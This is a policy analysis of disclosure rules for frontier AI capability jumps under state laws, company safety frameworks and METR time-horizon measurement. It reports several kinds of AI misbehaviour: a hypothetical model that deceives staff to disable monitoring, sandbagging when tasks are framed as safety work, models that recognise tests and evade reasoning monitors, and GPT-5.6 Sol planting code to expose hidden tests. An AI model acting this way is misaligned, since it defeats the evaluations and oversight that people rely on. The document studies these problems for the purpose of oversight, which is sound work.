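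California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. These provisions do not cover telling the press.

### A worked timeline

Suppose a large developer tests a new model on 1 February 2027 and finds that it has improved as much as the company's last two models combined. Staff use it internally for four months, and the company releases it on 1 June. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations. The company operates in all three states and sends them its summaries on 31 March and 30 June.

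| Date | Day | Event | What the states receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 0 | Test reveals the jump | Nothing | Nothing |
| 31 March | 58 | Summaries due | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Nothing |
| 1 June | 120 | Release | The published report | Transparency report |

On day 58, an office in each state may learn something about the new model if the company has assessed the risks of using it internally by then. If the latest assessment covers only older models, the states may not learn of the jump until day 120, when the public does. California might receive no summary before the release if the company has chosen to report every six months and the next summary is due in July.

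Suppose staff discover on 20 April, day 78, that the model deceived them to disable a monitoring system, and that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company must tell New York and Illinois by 23 April and California by 5 May. The public still receives nothing. California's and New York's offices could include the incident, without naming the company, in the yearly reports due to their legislatures and governors at the start of 2028. Illinois's first such report is due a year later.

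The release report on 1 June has to summarise the company's risk assessments, but it doesn't have to give the size of the jump or the date the company discovered it. If the company kept the model for its own researchers, there would be no release and therefore no public report.

### Keeping the rules up to date

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so that they do not become obsolete. The department must consider federal and international thresholds and comments from academics, companies and others. It must also weigh whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

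These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability tests. The department can only make recommendations, so any change needs a new law, which is slow given how quickly better algorithms weaken a compute threshold. The review also does not cover the events that trigger each duty. Even if California cut the threshold to 10^25 operations, companies would still not have to publish their reports until release.

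New York's office has broader power because it can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It might be able to require notice of a capability jump without new legislation, though a company could argue in court that this exceeds the office's authority.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that California asked for so little at first because acting too early can lock in bad rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, gives public bodies a role in verifying that evidence, and lets later laws build on what those bodies learn. The report treats some basic questions as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed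 the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

Singer and colleagues also say that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Concern about this possibility is one reason for proposals to make companies disclose how much AI contributes to building their models. SB 53's main public report comes too late to address the problem, since a company could automate much of its research with a model it never released.

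### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his preferred term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (named as SpaceX in the later announcement). The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

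The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

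None of these commitments requires a company to tell the government or the public what a model can do. The only item a company must announce is the roadmap, which concerns safety controls. An auditor might well learn of a capability jump, but none of the dated commitments requires the auditor to report it.

A separate executive order of June 2026 could give the federal government earlier access. If the developer agrees, officials can vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release (Newsday, 2026). In the timeline above, they could have examined the model from about 1 May, three months after the company found the jump. In September, a group of policy advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish the framework behind this vetting.

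### Industry's objections to wider duties

Even SB 53's modest duties met opposition, though Anthropic supported the bill. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to respond to late amendments.

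Critics of the state laws worry that rules will spread before anyone knows whether they work. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* gives the example of a 2025 California law on labelling AI-generated content. The governor asked the legislature to fix the law before it took effect, but by then New York, Florida and Virginia had taken up the idea. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues instead, on behalf of startups, that the shared template may suit the largest developers, but that rules for their models also affect the small companies that build products on those models.

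Supporters can reply that the laws' main duties fall on only a few rich companies. California's legislature also found that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The charge that companies face a confusing mixture of state rules is fairly weak here. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect already created such a standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that if Congress or a federal agency sets equivalent standards, companies can meet some of their state duties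 by following those instead.

Engine's objection has little force against a duty to report jumps in unreleased models, because startups cannot build products on a model they cannot use. R Street's warning is harder to dismiss, because none of the three states has tried a capability trigger and others might copy a bad one. California could limit that risk by first asking large developers to compare their best internal model with their best released one in the confidential summaries they already send. Officials could then see how often the gap changed sharply and how much the companies' measurements disagreed before lawmakers decided whether the public should receive the same notice.

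## Company thresholds for automated AI research

Under the state laws, each large developer chooses the capability thresholds in its own framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published thresholds before any of those laws existed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies. All three companies have a threshold for automated AI research, meaning AI that does the work of the people who build AI. A company with that capability could use one secret model to build the next. But the companies wrote these thresholds mainly to decide when they need stronger safeguards, and their promises to inform the public vary widely.

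### How each company defines the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two conditions for its automated AI research threshold, and meeting either is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean up to five times what those staff cost.

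The second condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in AI capabilities within one year, and automated research must plausibly be a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to meet the condition, because it does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

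Progress must be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose an index of progress used to rise by 10 points a year. Growth in computing power then slows, so that human researchers alone would now manage only 4 points, but AI raises the figure to 12. Progress is three times what it would be without AI, yet the condition is not met, because 12 is less than twice 10. Anthropic made this explicit in July, reasoning that if the overall rate is steady, there is a strong case that it will stay steady. That is reasonable for a rule meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but the condition would not warn outsiders that a company in this position already depended heavily on AI for its research.

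The table compares Anthropic's threshold with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1.

| Company and threshold | What counts as crossing | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles | Cost within 5×, or progress at 2× |
| OpenAI, High | Model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | None |
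| OpenAI, Critical | Research agent better than human scientists, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress at 5× |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | None |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Model could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities | Roughly equal cost |

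If AI tripled a project's rate of progress, the project would be over Anthropic's threshold but could still be under OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google DeepMind could argue that its own threshold had or had not been met, because it doesn't define "substantially" with a number. Its acceleration level also applies only after AI has sped up progress, whereas Anthropic's threshold can apply as soon as the company expects this to happen.

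OpenAI's definitions may soon change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company was still working on a way to codify its newer practices in late September. No replacement text was easy to find in early December, and OpenAI was still rating its models "High" and "Critical" in November. The 2025 definitions are therefore the best available guide.

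### How Anthropic's threshold has moved

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one required effective compute to grow as much in one year as it would in two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year, so the higher threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year.

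On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level research. A model could therefore cross the 2025 threshold and remain well below the current one.

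The rewrite did not reduce the information the public gets overall. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new policy added regular risk reports. But the episode shows that a company can redraw a threshold just as its models approach it. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

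Anthropic has also had to revise the second condition. The February text described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording in April and revised the threshold again in July, acknowledging that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the current policy, Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding.

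### What crossing sets off, and who finds out

When a model crosses Anthropic's threshold, the company plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, but Anthropic does not treat those goals as hard commitments. It makes a firmer promise to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead.

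Separately from its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an unreleased model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The rule covers risks from automated research and from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. It sets no fixed margin for how much greater the risks must be. Its main strength is that Anthropic could not avoid notice by splitting a jump into several small internal steps, because the comparison is with models the public has read about.

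The rule also has weaknesses. It doesn't define "significantly" with a number, and it compares risks rather than capabilities, so the company could find a large jump in capabilities and still conclude that its safeguards had kept the risk from rising. Anthropic makes the determination itself, and the 30-day period starts only when it does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic also publishes a general risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that does fully autonomous research on a large scale.

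OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and makes recommendations to the leadership, who decide. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, reaching High in the two risk categories other than self-improvement triggers security controls and, for models that OpenAI releases, safeguards against misuse. For self-improvement, High mainly requires tighter security. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

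The public usually learns that a model has crossed a threshold on the day it is released. OpenAI promises in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* from mid-2026. On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls it "our first externally released model" to reach that level. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier, which OpenAI's promise would not have required it to tell anyone outside the company.

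OpenAI has sometimes done more than its rule requires. It warned on 18 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and confirmed this on 1 September. The full account, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September, so the public had about two weeks' warning. OpenAI has not made such early announcements a general requirement.

Google DeepMind promises the least. If a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company only aims to share relevant information with the appropriate governments where this would help safety. It would not have to notify anyone about a model that crossed the threshold with good safeguards in place. Crossing the threshold does raise the recommended level of security, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before release or high-risk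 internal use. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the update an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

In the earlier example, a company discovers a large jump on 1 February 2027 and releases the model on 1 June. Under Anthropic's rule, the public would hear by 3 March if the company decided immediately that the risks were significantly greater. Under OpenAI's, the public would hear on 1 June, and under Google DeepMind's framework, it might never hear. Most experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted public disclosure whenever a company exceeds *any* threshold, which none of the three policies requires.

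### Why a threshold needs a testing schedule

A capability threshold has no effect until someone tests the model, because capability, unlike compute, isn't logged throughout training. A company could cross a threshold in March and discover it in September without breaking any rule about what to do after a crossing, so a second rule has to specify when to test.

Companies first tied their tests to effective compute. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling during training. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase or three months, and extended the time interval to six months in October 2024. The time intervals are meant to catch gains from post-training and better tools.

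Compute checkpoints arrive more often when the field moves faster. The table uses the two rates in Anthropic's example, 9-fold a year for normal progress and 81-fold for doubled progress, and assumes steady growth.

| Test after effective compute grows by | Interval at 9× a year | Interval at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4× | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6× | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

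When the pace of progress doubles, checkpoints based on effective compute come twice as often, which is when outsiders most need them, while calendar checkpoints come no more often than before. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of the ordinary ninefold, a year's worth of ordinary progress could pass between two tests six months apart. But anyone can check a date, whereas measuring effective compute requires estimating how much algorithms have improved. Ho and colleagues' estimates of that improvement range so widely that a company could, in good faith, place its checkpoint in very different months.

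A safety buffer can cover the time between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. Testing at every fourfold increase would then leave a factor of 1.5 to spare. A year later, Anthropic admitted that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods, and it dropped the sixfold figure. Google DeepMind now uses "alert thresholds", which should warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. It may test more often if progress makes its buffer look too small, but it doesn't publish the buffer's size.

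Anthropic explained that testing every three months meant its teams had to run tests when they could have been improving them. It also disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and that the delay had allowed better elicitation. No current policy sets a simple fixed interval for capability tests. Google DeepMind runs its full assessment before a new model's first external release, checks later versions for large changes after post-training, and repeats the full assessment if necessary. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers important agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier.

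Testing a model's ability to automate research just before release can be far too late. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months to speed up work on the next one, and releasing it adds little to the danger from that use.

### How tests understate what a model can do

Elicitation greatly affects test results. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which lets it try a task several times and keeps the best answer. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and the tester can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts have about an 89% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). The model would therefore cross a 50% threshold if it were allowed ten attempts, but not if it were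 allowed only one. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It has since replaced a rule that devoted 1% of compute to elicitation with a general requirement to match the effort an adversary would make.

Google DeepMind gives a reason why weak elicitation may be a smaller problem for AI research than for weapons or hacking. A company testing whether its model can help with weapons has to worry that attackers will try harder than its testers did. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than its own engineers do. It may therefore use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work, as well as test scores. This is a good argument, but such evidence appears only after staff have used the model for some time, so relying on it to make up for weak elicitation means a later warning.

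Models can also perform below their ability, and the wording of a task might be enough to cause this. In a hypothetical case, a model completes 30% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions present them as work on making AI more capable, but only 18% when they present the same tasks as safety research. The model would meet a 25% threshold only under the first description. To find out what the model can do, a tester would have to try several framings and count the best result.

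Testing a model under several framings would not reveal its full ability if it recognised every version as a test and held back each time. The tester would see consistently low scores and have no reason to doubt them.

This possibility is becoming harder to rule out. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading.

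Weak elicitation, late testing and deliberate underperformance cause missed jumps in capability and almost never false alarms, so it is safer to read a score as the least a model can do.

### METR's review of the evidence on Opus 4.6

As tests become less informative, companies rely more on the judgement of their staff. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed this argument in May, with access to some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

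METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and had found in earlier research that people answer similar surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

That miscount matters more in a small survey. Suppose 20 researchers answer and none thinks the model could do a colleague's job. Even if they were a random sample, as many as 14% of all staff could disagree, since a sample of 20 would then miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.86^20). The larger problem is that the survey measures opinions, and even a thousand respondents could all be wrong in the same way if none had tried giving the model a whole project.

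METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation, since AI could substantially speed up AI research well before it could do all of it, and that speed-up might contribute to a catastrophe. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier signs of progress. Anthropic has also used the trend in an internal index of benchmark scores as evidence. METR measured the speed-up more directly in October.

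Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By May it had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. The lack of such reports counts as evidence only because Anthropic had released the model. If the model had stayed inside the company, outsiders would have had only the flawed survey and whatever else Anthropic chose to show them. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence.

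### Earlier warning signs and tripwires

One fix is to report smaller capabilities that come before the dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, an AI testing group, proposed this in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). They call these precursory capabilities and sort them into zones by how close they are to a "red line". A developer would share each one as soon as internal tests revealed it, before deployment, and the information would get stronger protection as the model moved closer to the line. For automated AI research, the steps might be repairing a failed training run, then reproducing a published experiment, and eventually planning and completing a new project alone.

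This approach makes a late or weak test less serious, because missing one step leaves other chances to notice before the red line. OpenAI's High level already works somewhat like this. The public learned in November that a model had reached it, when none had yet reached Critical. But a superhuman research agent is far more capable than a good engineering assistant, and OpenAI has no level in between. Anthropic's old entry-level threshold could have served as one of these steps.

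More steps also mean more notices, and some will concern abilities that never lead to more serious ones. Pistillo and Stix would send the information to government AI safety institutes, so their proposal warns officials earlier but does not specify when the public should be told. A model might also acquire the abilities in an unexpected order, so not having reached any of the early steps is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

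Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) describes what a developer does when a model reaches a tripwire, a capability that the developer has named in advance and tied to specific precautions. If the precautions are not ready, the developer delays further development or deployment until they are. Because the company decides this before it has a valuable model and a close competitor, it is harder for it to explain away a later finding that the model has the capability.

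The promise is hard to keep when rivals have made none. Anthropic gave this reason for rewriting its policy in 2026, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now states many of its strongest measures as recommendations for the whole industry. That argument is weaker against a promise only to tell the public when a model crosses a threshold. Doing so gives rivals some information, but the company can keep working, so it could keep this promise alone.

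A threshold that triggers public notice would still depend on the company running the test. The rule could reduce the incentive to delay by treating an overdue test as a crossing of the threshold. A project that missed the deadline would then have to tell the public that it had not tested its model in time.

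## The length of tasks a model can complete

Each company words its thresholds for automated AI research differently, which makes them hard to compare. METR measures all models on one scale, the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A notice in these units would be easier for people outside the field to understand than one that gave a count of operations or an index score.

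### How METR calculates the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes about an hour. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs much faster on graphics chips takes about eight hours.

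METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It paid them bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR estimated the length of tasks for which it had no reliable human time.

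The model then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Partial progress usually counts as failure. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever β is. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, the curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The model's chance of success on a four-hour task is 20% on the same curve.

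A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

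### Three triggers applied to the models of 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). In January 2026 METR released a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, re-measured the newer models on it, and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

The table applies two possible triggers to leading models from this period. The level trigger is met when a model's horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week, and the change trigger is met when a model at least doubles the best earlier horizon. The first three rows use METR's January estimates. The others use METR's data file, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced in October 2026.

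| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Level: 40 hours | Change: double the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1.0 h (0.5–1.8) | silent | – |
| o3, April 2025 | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) | silent | fires |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) | silent | silent |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | silent | silent |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | silent | silent |
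| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | silent | fires |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | silent | silent |

The level trigger never fires. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, the rate in the October data file, it would have passed 40 hours around September 2026, but METR had added no new models to its public chart since May. A lower level would soon have been out of date. Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and within weeks wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

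The change trigger fires for o3, but only just, since the model scored 121 minutes and needed 120. On METR's older tasks, o3 scored 94 minutes against 56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trigger would not have fired. The trigger also misses gains that build up over several models. The best horizon nearly tripled in the eight months between o3 and GPT-5.2, yet no single model doubled the one before. Comparing each model with the last one that required notice would catch such gains. Opus 4.5 would then have set off the trigger too, because its horizon was more than double o3's.

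The apparent doubling in February almost disappears when the same curves are read at 80% success, where GPT-5.2's horizon was 66 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 70. The early Mythos Preview reached about 3.1 hours at 80%, slightly more than twice the previous best of 90 minutes from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rule based on 50% success would have required notice of Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview, and a rule based on 80% would have required the reverse. The 80% figure is more relevant to a company deciding how much work to hand over without checking it.

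A rate trigger could require notification when the doubling time for task length falls to half its long-run value. METR's later fit gives a long-run value of 196 days on either set of tasks, so the threshold would be 98 days.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Rate: 98 days or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | silent on both |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | fires on the new tasks only |

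METR's revision of its tasks would therefore have set off the trigger. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A regulator using this trigger would have to recalculate the old trend whenever the tasks changed, but METR could not re-measure some older models because they were no longer available.

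Opinions also differ on how long the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, estimates that the length of tasks models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

It is also unclear which project should give notice when a trend speeds up, because the trend combines models from several companies. A trend for one company would rest on very few data points. Anthropic's horizon doubled about every two months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and about every four months between Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview. The trigger would require notice in February but not in April, although the April model was stronger.

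### How uncertain the estimate for Mythos Preview is

METR described the early Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from its tasks and the model's attempts, refitting the curve each time, and keeping the middle 95% of the results. The top of this interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. That is about eleven and a half months of progress at 129 days per doubling, or about eight months at the 89-day pace since 2024.

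It is therefore unclear whether this model has passed a 40-hour threshold. If a rule required notice only when the lower end of the interval passed 40 hours, no model in the table would have come close. Opus 4.6 would already have required notice in February if the upper end were enough. Which end the rule uses matters more here than whether the threshold is 40 hours or 30.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the horizon measured for a single model. All the models face the same tasks, so an easy sample makes every horizon too long. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. This favours triggers based on change or rate of change, though less so once only the newest model solves the hardest tasks.

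Near the top of the scale, a single task can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR (2026) also found a mistake in its curve-fitting that had made the 14.5-hour estimate too high. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. If a notification threshold had fallen between the original and corrected estimates, a project could have had to give notice in February and withdraw it in March without anyone retesting the model.

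### Running out of long tasks

The intervals are widest for the strongest models because METR has few tasks that those models fail. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires both shorter tasks that it completes and longer ones that it fails. Of the 228 tasks, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so a trigger set at a working week is well outside the reliable range.

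The main obstacle to testing people on longer tasks is finding them, since few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take a test. Money is a smaller obstacle. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Having three people attempt each of 100 such tasks would cost at least $2.4 million, a small fraction of the roughly $71 million in new commitments that METR announced in August, according to its *Updates*.

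Long tasks are also less likely to suit a test. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours depends on colleagues and on decisions made along the way. It suggests alternatives such as training AI judges to estimate difficulty and using records of how people use the models. Many of these alternatives would not produce a figure in human hours, so a law that named a time horizon would need a new unit as well as a new number.

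An 80% horizon would keep the measure usable for longer. The early Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours, which is narrower than at 50%. If the horizon doubled every 129 days, models would take about ten more months to reach 16 hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result. The same problem affects an 80% horizon, though less severely.

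### Cheating, and the measures METR has turned to

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard set-up. In some attempts the model planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

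METR considers none of these figures robust. The second and third would exceed a 40-hour trigger, but the first would not. The same is true of a trigger set at double the early Mythos Preview's horizon. The usual rule also shortens the measured horizon of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR concluded that the model it tested was not far beyond the state of the art, but had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

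In November, Kinniment and colleagues warned that research-relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure, a problem METR had already met in several forms. Besides the shortage of long tasks and the cheating, METR's *Notes* describe recent models as increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment from tests of their capabilities, often because an environment looks fake. METR also had to redesign its study of programmers' productivity in February because AI use had become so widespread that it skewed who took part.

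METR now combines several kinds of evidence. It collaborated on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software, and by April models could complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. This is compatible with a horizon of about 17 hours, because the curve for the early Mythos Preview, extended beyond its reliable range, gives about a one-in-three chance of success on a 40-hour task. METR has also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though it advises scepticism about the size of the effect.

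On 30 November METR published a pilot experiment that may suit a change trigger better than the time horizon does. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. This design measures how much the new model adds, and nobody has to work without AI. The pilot covers only one task so far, and a regulator would need many more before attaching a legal duty to the result.

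### Whether human hours measure the right thing

Critics object that nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In response, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including science questions, robotics and self-driving. Growth rates were broadly similar, but the horizons were very different, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all useful work. A trigger based on a doubling of the horizon would therefore apply fairly well across fields, but a 40-hour horizon describes only software tasks. The bias towards software matters less for a trigger aimed at automated AI research, since much of that research consists of writing and running code.

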